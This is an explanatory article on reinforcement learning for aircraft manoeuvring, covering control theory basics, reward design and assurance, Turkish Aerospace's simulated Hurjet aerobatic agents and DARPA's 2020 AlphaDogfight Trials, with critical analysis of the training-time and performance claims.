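# Reinforcement learning for aircraft manoeuvring: cost, training time and the problem of assurance

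## How aircraft are flown and how a controller is trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) covers its use in collision avoidance, air traffic flow, maintenance scheduling, airline seat pricing and flight control. Flying manoeuvres is one of the harder uses. The trained program, or agent, either moves the aircraft's controls or gives commands to the system that moves them. Such agents have flown aerobatics in simulation, and have also flown small drones and full-size fighters.

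Supporters claim that an agent takes less time and money to train than a human pilot. Critics claim that nobody can yet assure one, which means providing evidence and argument that it is safe enough for its use. Both claims could be true, because an agent that takes little time and money to train could still be very hard to assure. Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that a design meets its safety rules.

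### The controls and the layers above them

*Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, describes the effects of an aeroplane's three main sets of movable surfaces. The elevator, on the tail, pitches the nose up or down. The ailerons, on the trailing edges of the wings, move in opposite directions and roll the aircraft. The rudder, on the fin, yaws the nose left or right. The throttle sets the engine's thrust.

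These controls interfere with one another. When a pilot rolls to the right, the left aileron goes down, and the left wing gains drag as well as lift. The nose therefore swings left, away from the turn, until the pilot corrects it with rudder. A banked turn also needs more lift than level flight, so the pilot has to use more elevator. The controls feel soft and sluggish when the aircraft is slow and become firmer as it accelerates. Any controller, whether engineers design it by hand or train it, has to cope with both the interference between controls and the change in response with speed.

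In light aircraft, rods and cables connect the stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, an electrical link replaces them, and a computer runs the flight control law, the fast calculation that turns a command into surface movements. Slower layers sit above this law. *Reinforcement learning for UAV flight controls* (Khanzada, Maqsood and Basit, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a small fixed-wing drone. An inner loop uses gyroscope and accelerometer readings to make rapid corrections that keep the aircraft stable, while an outer loop holds height and heading so that the drone passes through its waypoints. Guidance turns the mission's aims into the heights, speeds and attitudes that these loops must achieve. Air combat adds a top layer of tactics, in which a pilot or program makes decisions such as whether to press an attack or break away.

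Engineers can put a learned program at any of these levels. In *Training Strategies for Reinforcement Learning-based Fixed-Wing UAV Flight Control System*, a study from Middle East Technical University, the agent works in the outer loop, where it receives errors in height and heading and outputs roll, pitch and yaw angles. Conventional controllers below it stabilise the aircraft's rotation. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) give their agent a pilot's aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle controls. On a fly-by-wire fighter, a conventional control law may still process the stick command before it reaches the control surface, and it often limits how hard the aircraft can pull.

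The harm a mistake can do depends largely on the control layer at which the agent acts. If a guidance agent chooses a wrong heading, the aircraft remains stable but flies the wrong way, and a person or another system has some time to notice. A wrong surface deflection on an agile airframe can cause loss of control almost at once. A report that an AI "flew" an aircraft could refer to either kind of agent, but a successful flight by a guidance agent is only weak evidence about an agent that replaces the flight control law.

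### Conventional control laws

Automatic flight is much older than machine learning. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to 1912, when the Sperry Corporation built an autopilot that worked the elevator and rudder from measurements of heading and attitude. A common building block today is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which computes a command *u* from the error *e*, the difference between the value wanted and the value measured:

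u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

For a pitch controller, the first term moves the elevator in proportion to the current error. The second builds up if a small error persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. The three constants K are the gains.

Engineers usually choose gains from a model of the aircraft. They take its equations of motion at one combination of speed and height and replace them with a linear approximation that holds for small departures from that condition. From this they can calculate stability margins, which an independent reviewer can check on paper. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could strengthen before oscillations stop dying away, and the phase margin is the extra lag that could be added before the same happens. Engineers repeat the exercise across the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights, attitudes and loads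 within which the aircraft can safely fly. The computer then changes the gains as flight conditions change, a method called gain scheduling.

The margins do not prove that the real aircraft is stable. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) points out that an aircraft with strongly non-linear aerodynamics can be unstable at some flight condition and still pass every check on the linear model. The real airflow may also differ from the modelled one, which weakens any argument from margins. Khanzada and colleagues add that PID controllers perform worse when the model is uncertain or when pitch and roll affect each other strongly. But the assumptions behind the conventional calculation are explicit, so engineers know roughly where to distrust it. The interception paper also suggests a compromise in which a learned program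 adjusts the gains of a conventional law, but only within bounds that keep the linear margins adequate. Its designers could then follow something close to the present certification procedure.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning searches for a control law instead of deriving one. At each time step the agent receives the aircraft's state, which includes its speed, height, attitude and rates of rotation, and perhaps its distance from a target. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action such as a set of stick and throttle commands. The simulator then calculates where the aircraft goes next and returns a single number, the reward. This cycle repeats until the manoeuvre is over or the aircraft has strayed too far, which ends the episode. The next episode often begins from a different starting condition.

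Engineers use the reward to specify how they want the aircraft to fly. Cilan and colleagues, for example, increase the reward as the aircraft's attitude and speed approach their targets and reduce it for abrupt changes of command, which would make the aircraft oscillate.

Razzaghi and colleagues set out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

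J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The E stands for an average over many episodes, because gusts, starting conditions and the policy's random element vary between episodes.

An invented example shows the effect of this objective. Suppose the task is to pull out of a dive, an episode has three steps, and γ is 0.9. A gentle policy earns 0.6 at every step, for a total of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626. A harsh policy earns 1.0 at every step when it works, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In half of all episodes, though, the harsh pull stalls the wing after the first step, and the episode ends with a total of 1.0. The harsh policy's expected return is therefore half of 2.71 plus half of 1.0, or 1.855. Because this is higher than 1.626, training would favour the harsh policy, even though it stalls the aircraft in half of all episodes.

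Adding a penalty for stalling reverses the ranking of the two policies. If a stall subtracts 1 point at the second step, a failed episode is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the harsh policy's average drops to 1.405. Removing the fixed end of the episode would also reverse the ranking. With the stall still possible only after the first step, the gentle policy would score 6.0 and the harsh one 5.5, because each failure would forfeit a long run of later rewards. The ranking therefore depends on engineers' decisions about scoring. Because the objective is still an average, a policy can have an excellent expected return and still fail badly on rare occasions, and those failures matter most to someone deciding whether an aircraft is safe.

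### Actor-critic methods and hyper-parameters

A policy network may have many thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the expected return, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that raises it. When an episode of several hundred commands ends well, it is difficult to work out which commands deserve credit for the score.

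Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two functions together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come from a given state. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, and compares the sum with its estimate for the old state. If the sum is higher, the action turned out better than expected and the update makes it more likely. If the sum is lower, the update makes the action less likely. The algorithm also uses the difference to correct the critic. After training, only the actor is needed to fly the aircraft.

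Work on aircraft often uses two actor-critic algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO restricts how much the policy can change in one round of training, because large updates can ruin a policy that was working. SAC adds to the reward a term for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are, which keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise settle early on mediocre behaviour. SAC can also reuse stored experience from older versions of the policy. PPO gathers new experience for each round, so it tends to need more simulated flying, though many copies of the simulator can run at once to supply it.

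Both algorithms depend on hyper-parameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. They include the size of each update, the discount factor and the number of layers in the networks. Good values are hard to work out in advance, so engineers try several, and each trial may be a complete training run. A published training time may leave out the failed runs and the weeks that people spent rewriting the reward, and so understate the cost of developing the controller.

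### Simulators and the gap between simulation and flight

Training of this kind can take millions of time steps, and an untrained policy acts more or less at random, so training in a real aeroplane is not feasible. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes simulators as providing "unlimited experience, perfect observability, safe failures". A simulator can also run faster than real time.

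For manoeuvring, the simulator generally needs six degrees of freedom: movement along three axes and rotation about three. Simpler models treat the aircraft as a moving point, which may be enough for studying tactics but leaves out the rotation that the control surfaces produce. One of the six equations, in the simplified form that Khanzada and colleagues use, gives the rate at which the roll rate *p* changes:

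dp/dt = [L − (I_zz − I_yy)qr] / I_xx

Here L is the rolling moment from the air, *q* and *r* are the rates of pitch and yaw, and the I terms describe how the aircraft's mass is spread about each axis. The product *qr* means that an aircraft pitching and yawing at once may start to roll even with the ailerons neutral. Both rates are zero in steady straight flight, so a linear approximation made there drops the term, which can matter a good deal in a violent manoeuvre. Training on the full equations exposes an agent to this effect, which is one reason engineers hope for more from learned controllers at the edges of the flight envelope.

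The rest of the simulator is less exact. Aerodynamic forces typically come from tables indexed by speed, height and the angle of the wing to the airflow, while separate models simulate actuator lag and sensor noise. Khanzada and colleagues say their simulator omits structural bending, loss of satellite navigation, wind-shear gradients, servo failures, rain, icing, and the change in lift close to the ground. Different groups can start from JSBSim, an open-source flight model popular in this research, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the data for the particular aircraft.

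The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller trained in a simulator flies a real aircraft. Razzaghi and colleagues regard some gap as unavoidable, since no simulator copies the world perfectly. Reinforcement learning may make it worse, because a search over millions of steps can find a manoeuvre that scores well only because of an error in the model. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated mass, delays, winds and other conditions between episodes so that the policy has to work across the whole range. This protects against wrong values for things the simulator includes, but not against effects it leaves out, such as ice.

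*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), another survey, presents simulation as the cost-effective way to develop robots, provided that researchers understand where it differs from reality. For aircraft, most of the saving that supporters point to comes from using a simulator, but checking the simulator against the real aircraft requires flight tests, which are expensive because they need crews and fuel.

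### Learned systems, learning systems and what remains to assure

Engineers usually freeze a reinforcement learning policy when training ends and load it onto the aircraft as a fixed function, so the controller does not continue learning in flight. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls this a learned system, and uses the term learning system for one that continues to change in operation. A manufacturer can test a frozen version and submit it for approval, then repeat the process for each update. A learning system may change during a flight, so the evidence has to cover the learning process as well. Some of the controllers that Razzaghi and colleagues discuss are learning systems that revise their policies from sensor data to cope with faults and changing conditions.

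Freezing the policy stops it from changing during inspection, but there is no simple equivalent of the gain and phase margins to check. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a single neural network is the whole controller and is designed without a prior model of the aircraft, its stability has often lacked a sound mathematical basis. Regulators are also at an early stage. The FAA acknowledged in its roadmap that industry had no method for assuring AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, did not extend its draft guidance to reinforcement learning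 until the version it released for comment that summer.

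## Turkish Aerospace's aerobatic agents for the Hurjet trainer

The Hurjet is a two-seat supersonic jet trainer that Turkish Aerospace developed to replace the Turkish Air Force's T-38 trainers and the F-5s it uses for aerobatic displays. The first one intended for the air force flew for 18 minutes on 30 August 2026, according to AVweb's *First Turkish Air Force Hürjet Makes Maiden Flight*. In April 2026, five of the company's engineers published three papers on the same day from its artificial intelligence projects related to the Hurjet. Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to return the aircraft to level flight after a stall or spin. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, worked on keeping the aircraft from hitting the ground.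 In the third paper, the aerobatics study, Cilan and colleagues want agents that can fly manoeuvres in a simulator to help train future pilots.

Their agents learned three standard manoeuvres. A loop is a full circle in the vertical plane. An Immelmann turn is the first half of a loop followed by a half roll, which leaves the aircraft upright, higher and flying in the opposite direction. In a barrel roll, the aircraft rotates once about its long axis while following a corkscrew path.

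### Earlier controllers that learned from pilots

A learning program can use a pilot's example in two ways. In supervised imitation, also called behavioural cloning, the program learns to give the command the pilot gave in the same situation. Alternatively, the example defines only the path to fly, and the controller finds its own commands for following it. Cilan and colleagues used the second method, largely because others had trouble with behavioural cloning.

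Cloning is the older idea in simulated flight. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged the actions of people flying a simulator and turned the logs into decision trees that served as an autopilot. Three pilots flew a fixed flight plan thirty times in a simulated Cessna 150, according to *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*. In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) cloned aerobatic flying with a neural network. They collected 162 Immelmann turns from 25 amateur volunteers and scored each on geometric errors, such as how far the half loop departed from a true semicircle. Training on the best 75 per cent gave a better controller than training on everything, but cutting to the best 60 per cent made it worse, probably because too few examples remained.

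Errors compound in cloning. A slightly wrong command takes the aircraft somewhere the pilot never went, where the program has no example to copy, so its next command is likely to be worse. Sever, Demir and colleagues measured this with pilot data from Turkish Aerospace in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024). On a simulated split-S, a half roll followed by a downward half loop, their plain clone had a mean squared error of 0.154 rad²/s² in its rates of rotation. They then let a conventional controller take over whenever the clone strayed, and added its corrections to the training data. Two rounds of this reduced the error to 0.011.

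When Sever and colleagues made the simulated aircraft heavier, their imitation policy began the manoeuvres smoothly but failed to complete them. They froze that policy and trained a reinforcement learning agent to add corrections to its commands, which let the heavier aircraft finish the same manoeuvres without a new demonstration. Because the agent learned by trial and error, its training included the consequences of its own mistakes, which the recordings lacked.

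The best-known example of the path-following approach is Stanford University's aerobatic helicopter, a physical radio-controlled model about 1.4 metres long, described in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006). A human pilot flew it first, and the team fitted equations of motion to the flight data. Five minutes of upright flying gave enough data for the flips and rolls. The team then computed a controller by repeatedly approximating these equations as linear around the current path and solving for the best response. They called this reinforcement learning because the controller maximises an expected sum of rewards, but it had no neural network and did no random exploration, which would have crashed the helicopter.

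Abbeel and colleagues' first controllers switched rapidly between high and low commands on the real helicopter, so the team added a penalty for changing the command from one time step to the next, which the Turkish agents also have. The helicopter then completed flips, rolls and "funnels", in which it circles sideways with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. Its root-mean-square position error over twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel was 1.5 metres. The team said expert pilots could hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

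In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) rated their earlier helicopter flips and rolls as novice-level. One reason was that the team had written the target path by hand. For the later work, they collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, kept roughly the best five, aligned them in time and inferred the path the pilot seemed to be aiming for. Hand-written paths had failed repeatedly for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an inverted pendulum, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. In a full display routine, the position error was 3.29 metres on the first autonomous flight and 1.75 metres after the team refined the model with data from similar flights. Their expert pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

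The Register's *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* (2008) objected to headlines about helicopters teaching themselves, and proposed "human pilot programs computer autopilot using sensor-equipped helicopter" as more accurate. That description is fair, because the pilot supplied the manoeuvre and the program worked out how to repeat it accurately. Cilan and colleagues divide the work in much the same way.

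### Turning a recording into a moving target

Turkish Aerospace's test pilots flew the manoeuvres in an advanced simulator. The engineers used only one recording of each, because simulator sessions with experienced pilots were expensive and the team expected professionals to fly close to the intended path in a single attempt.

The engineers kept four quantities from every time step of each recording: roll, yaw, flight-path angle and Mach number. Flight-path angle is the angle between the aircraft's direction of travel and the horizontal, and Mach number is its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. They preferred flight-path angle to pitch because two aircraft can point their noses equally high and still climb at different angles. They left out position because the same manoeuvre traces a different path at another height or in another aircraft. Yaw is measured from the starting heading,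 which the simulator randomises for each episode, so the agent learns to fly the manoeuvre in any direction.

At each training step, the simulator takes the next entry in the recording as the target. The agent receives the aircraft's error relative to the target, along with its height, speed, attitude, rates of rotation, control-surface positions and previous command. It responds with aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. The simulator then moves to the next target, whether or not the aircraft has reached the current one. Because the targets change quickly, the engineers also gave the agent the fraction of the manoeuvre remaining, which they found improved its learning.

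Reading the recording more slowly stretches the manoeuvre into a bigger loop. The agent has to know the stretching factor, because otherwise the same observations can require different commands, and training had difficulty converging without it. The team tried this only on the loop. The Hurjet cannot pitch fast enough to complete a loop in 15 seconds, which limits how quickly the recording can be read.

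A recording also contains the pilot's small errors. The Stanford researchers could separate these from the pilot's intention by comparing several demonstrations, which is impossible with a single recording. Cilan and colleagues noticed that most of the manoeuvres had a simple structure. A loop, for example, begins in wings-level flight, then the flight-path angle climbs at a steady rate to 90 degrees while roll stays at zero and yaw stays at its starting value. They wrote such target sequences by hand and adjusted details such as the rate of climb until an aircraft could fly them.

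Agents learned about equally well from both kinds of target. Hand-written paths produced smoother flying, which made the agent seem less like a human pilot. These paths worked better here than they had at Stanford, perhaps because a jet's loop is much easier to describe than a helicopter's tic-toc. The engineers still warn that designing such a path takes expert knowledge of the manoeuvre.

### What the reward encourages

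The reward has eight components: a tracking score for each of the four targets, and a penalty for abrupt changes in each of the four commands. Demir and colleagues, who used the same scheme for upset recovery, print the formula for a tracking component in full. The difference between the target and the actual value is divided by a scale *s*, and the result sets the reward *r*:

e = |target − actual| / s

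r = 1 − e/(1 + e) = 1/(1 + e)

With an illustrative scale of 5 degrees, the rewards are as follows.

| Error | Scaled error e | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20° | 4 | 0.20 |
| 40° | 8 | 0.11 |

Halving an error of 40 degrees raises the reward by only 0.09, while eliminating an error of 5 degrees raises it by 0.50. An agent far from the target therefore still gains a little by moving towards it, but an agent that is nearly there gains much more by removing the remaining error.

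The curve also has the drawback that high accuracy in one part of a manoeuvre can make up for a large error in another. An agent with a constant error of 5 degrees earns 0.50 at every step. An agent with no error for half the manoeuvre and an error of 20 degrees for the other half earns an average of 0.60, although its mean error is twice as large.

The scale *s* determines how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If *s* were 1 degree, an error of 5 degrees would earn only 0.17, and an untrained agent far from the target would get almost the same reward for one bad action as for another. If *s* were 50 degrees, the same error would earn 0.91, leaving the agent little to gain by improving. Cilan and colleagues chose their scales by plotting such curves and experimenting, then used the same scales for all manoeuvres.

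The weights, by contrast, change with the manoeuvre. For the loop, most of the weight is on flight-path angle, while for the barrel roll, roll has a high weight. The aerobatics paper does not list the values, but for upset recovery Demir and colleagues use 0.75 for flight-path angle, 0.25 for roll, and −0.1 each for changes in the aileron and elevator commands. If both angles have a scale of 5 degrees, a flight-path error of 5 degrees with a roll error of 20 degrees earns 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425. Swapping the two errors gives 0.275, so the agent earns more by correcting its flight path first.

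The penalties on command changes are proportional to the size of the change, and the largest possible aileron movement in one step incurs a penalty of 0.1. Without these penalties, the recovery agent's commands oscillated. When the engineers made the penalties too heavy, the agent stopped acting, since keeping the stick still was the surest way to avoid a penalty.

Demir and colleagues also had trouble with an incomplete reward. Their early recovery agents often exposed the pilot to negative g, the force that lifts a pilot out of the seat, so the engineers began ending any episode in which g fell below −2. From a steep climb, the retrained agent kept the aircraft inverted while it brought the nose down, then rolled upright. The aerobatic reward has no component for g, height or position. Following a test pilot's attitude and speed should keep the loads roughly similar to the pilot's, but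 a loop that drifted sideways or finished too low could still score well.

### What the agents learned to do

Cilan and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic in a modified version of Gym-JSBSim, a package that connects the JSBSim flight model to reinforcement learning software. *Autonomous control of simulated fixed wing aircraft* (2018) introduced the package, along with agents that could hold height and heading but did less well at turning. The engineers used the F-16 model that comes with JSBSim and added their company's model of the Hurjet.

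The engineers trained a separate model for each manoeuvre. The algorithm's default hyper-parameters gave unsatisfactory results, so they searched for better ones, which took "maybe up to one week". After a thorough search, models with different reward weights were equally capable. But because the search was slow, the engineers mostly adjusted the weights by hand. Longer manoeuvres needed more training and tended to accumulate errors. The loop needed an especially thorough hyper-parameter search.

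The week is the only duration the paper gives for developing an agent. It does not report how long a training run took, how many simulated steps it used or what computers it ran on. It does suggest that development effort grows with the number of manoeuvres, because each one needs its own target sequence and its own training. The study is therefore weak evidence that an agent is quicker to train than a pilot, who does not start from nothing with each new manoeuvre.

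The team also tried the method on 27 other trajectories created by pilots and saw "similar learning performance". They conclude that it can teach any manoeuvre an aircraft can physically perform. This is plausible for manoeuvres of similar length and difficulty, but the general claim goes further than their evidence.

Individual agents varied in how well they handled conditions outside their training. Most training began at 4,000 feet, near the height at which the test pilots had flown. An agent trained on the loop could also fly it from other heights, because a loop passes through a wide band of altitude and training had already covered much of it. The barrel roll stays near one height, and it became distorted when the engineers started it at other heights. Air density changes with height and alters the effect of each control movement, so an agent trained at only one height has little basis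 for adjusting. Training from 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 feet taught agents to handle the variation but took longer.

The engineers also ran manoeuvres one after another, so that the second began in whatever state the first had left the aircraft, and the agents flew it with "similar quality". This is a more realistic test than starting from level flight, though a well-flown loop probably still ends in a state close to those in training. The team hopes to build longer sequences from a small set of basic manoeuvres and eventually to cover the whole flight envelope that way. Freitas and colleagues had already chained three cloned manoeuvres in a simulator, but a standard autopilot flew the aircraft straight for ten seconds between each pair.

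### The comparison with a professional pilot

Cilan and colleagues say that their final models, which they evaluated with simulation data and test pilots, "can match the quality of a professional pilot". They publish little evidence for this. For each of the three manoeuvres, they plot the target trajectory, the flown trajectory and the agent's commands, so readers can compare the two trajectories by eye. They do not say how many test pilots took part, what the pilots were asked to judge or how they rated the flying. The pilots and engineers all worked for Turkish Aerospace, and nothing indicates that the pilots judged the flights without knowing which were the agent's.

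The results also leave out basic statistics, including the average and worst error for each of the four targets, the number of attempts and the failure rate. They don't include a measure of how closely a test pilot can repeat the same manoeuvre, and without one, "matching" a pilot has no clear meaning. An agent that follows one recording closely has shown that it can track a target, whereas the pilot who made the recording was not tracking anything. For the hand-made targets, there is no pilot's flight to match.

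Other studies in this section did better on some of these points. Stanford published position errors and its expert's verdict on real flights. Freitas and colleagues scored people and controllers with the same formulas, and admitted that five runs of each controller did not allow "any advanced statistics". *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of drones, reports success rates from 50 test flights, including 78 per cent under demanding conditions. Even the Turkish team's recovery paper gives two timed comparisons. In one, the aircraft started banked at 100 degrees and climbing at 45 degrees. The agent levelled the wings in about 6 seconds, while a conventional controller took about 8 and never brought the flight path fully level. Two cases are far too few to establish reliability, but they are results a reader can check.

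The Turkish agents flew only in simulation, so the aerobatics study provides no evidence on whether they could fly a real Hurjet. This matters less for a training simulator, where an agent needs less assurance because its failure would waste a lesson but endanger nobody.

The study also provides limited evidence about replacing pilots, because its agents are meant to help train more of them. The agents depend on skilled pilots for examples, or on engineers who understand a manoeuvre well enough to write it down. One good recording could in principle serve every student who uses the simulator, so instructors would not have to keep flying the same demonstration. The paper describes no trial with students, so whether they would learn well this way is unknown. The agents trained on hand-made targets fly more smoothly and less like humans, which might give students a clearer model to copy or set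 a standard they cannot reach by hand.

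## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

The Turkish agents had a path to follow, but in close-range air combat, or dogfighting, the right path depends on what the opponent does next, so it cannot be taken from a recording. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, set up the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight. The trials were a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger DARPA programme that aimed to move such agents from simulators to small drones and then to full-size jets.

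The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. Its staff recount the contest's history in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). DARPA picked eight teams and offered no prize money. The entrants ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). In November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents that the laboratory had programmed. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The teams' agents first fought one another in May 2020, and the final took place online from 18 to 20 August.

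### The rules and the result

The laboratory extended Gym-JSBSim, the package that the Turkish engineers later used, so that two F-16s could fight in it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the Lockheed Martin team that came second, describes the rules. The agents sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands to the F-16's flight control system up to 50 times per simulated second, so they replaced the pilot but left the flight control law in place.

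The only weapon was the gun, and the simulator did not model shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, two degrees wide, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

In the trials, damage was 1.0 when the aircraft were 500 feet apart, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. It was also zero when they were closer than 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

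Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the tournament. Its agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences' agent by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed's by 16 to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Banger was a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. A US Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by Banger.

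The contest rules barred agents from learning during the event, so Heron's agent was a learned system in the FAA's sense. Banger could adapt, and he survived longer in each round. In the last round he turned hard out of the agent's plane of attack, which prolonged the fight, but he still lost.

Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, but Pope and colleagues report that the runner-up, Lockheed's agent, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Heron's 5–0 win therefore probably depended heavily on the conditions of the contest as well as on Heron's method.

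### One network or several layers

Some contestants relied on expert systems, in which people write the tactics as rules. The laboratory's own scripted opponents worked this way. For example, when one detected an aircraft closing from behind, it could slow down sharply so that the attacker flew past. Such rules are easy to read, but they cover only the situations their authors thought of.

Lockheed's engineers built a layered agent. They trained three policies with soft actor-critic, each with its own reward. The first tried to get into the "control zone" behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot shake off the attacker. The other two were shooters, one aggressive and one conservative. A fourth network, the policy selector, chose among these policies ten times a second. Aurora built several kinds of agent, including an expert system and a layered one, which its engineers describe in *The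 intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021). They wanted layers partly because these make an agent's behaviour easier to explain, and they concluded that performance and trust are "hard to balance".

Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, told Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that the company used reinforcement learning for everything "from controlling the aircraft to tactical decision making". Heron did not tell the agent that a fight has an approach phase and a shooting phase, so the agent had to discover any useful tactics while learning to control the aircraft.

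Heron trained the agent by self-play, in which programs improve by fighting other programs. An agent that practises only against its own latest version may learn to beat only one style of flying. Heron's developers told The Decoder that they therefore trained over 100 agents with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and made a further agent fight each of them repeatedly. Lockheed similarly trained its agent through self-play and against thirty opponents, matching it more often with the ones it had difficulty beating.

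Darcey credited the victory to learning the whole task in one piece. Heron's engineer Ben Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that the agent also benefited from issuing commands only about ten times a second, compared with about 50 for most rivals. This made its flying smoother, and Bell thought it also forced the agent to commit to a trajectory that would keep the opponent in its sights. Either explanation could be right, but the teams also differed in their rewards, their practice opponents and probably their computing power, so the tournament cannot show which difference decided the result.

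A layered agent is somewhat easier to inspect. Lockheed's engineers could plot which policy was active at each moment of a fight and compare it with the geometry. But each policy was itself a network with 12,288 hidden units, and the plot does not explain why a policy moved the elevator as it did.

### The figure of 4 billion

Heron's agent "had flown 4 billion dogfights", equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience, according to *AI Versus Ace*, a news item about the contest. Behr, in *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation*, reports over 4 billion simulations. Neither version can be right if a simulation means a whole fight, because 4 billion fights in 12 years would have to average less than a tenth of a second each. At a minute each, they would have taken about 7,600 years.

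The two numbers agree if the 4 billion are control steps. At Bell's rate of about ten commands a second, 4 billion steps take 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years. The company statement that Behr quotes mentions a "novel training pipeline" but gives no count, so this reading is an inference, though no other seems to fit.

The Center for Public Integrity reported that the contestants' agents had practised in "thousands of simulations" over a year, which looks far too low for Heron. If no practice fight exceeded the contest's limit of 300 seconds, 400 million seconds would contain at least 1.3 million fights. The Center's figure may describe other teams better, since Pope and colleagues mention tens of thousands of engagements in a single training run.

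The agent's "12 years of experience" is a poor comparison with a pilot's career, because no pilot spends 12 years continuously in the air. The agent's 400 million seconds are about 111,000 hours, roughly 55 times Banger's 2,000 hours in the F-16. In that time Banger had also learned to take off, land, navigate and work with other aircraft, while the agent had learned to fight one opponent with a gun. Hour for hour, the agent learned much more slowly than the pilot. It finished sooner because the simulator ran faster than real time and developers can run many copies at once.

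Calendar time is therefore the better measure of speed, and Lockheed's records are more informative than Heron's. Each of Lockheed's lower policies took up to a month to reach full performance, and the selector took up to a week. One training machine had 64 processors and eight graphics cards, and ran 21 copies of the simulator. The team evaluated 13 versions of the complete agent before choosing one, and a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays to help it revise the rewards. The whole contest lasted about a year. Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, wrote that the teams had produced an AI able to beat a top pilot "in months", mostly by applying known techniques. That claim is fair for this one task, in a simulator that someone else had built for the teams.

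### How the scoring produced head-on attacks

Heron's agent won largely by flying straight at its opponent and shooting as the two aircraft closed. It sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In training, US pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart. The Navy commander explained in The War Zone that the training rules also prohibit gun attacks from ahead, because two aircraft pointing at each other can easily collide. The tactic is risky in combat too, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

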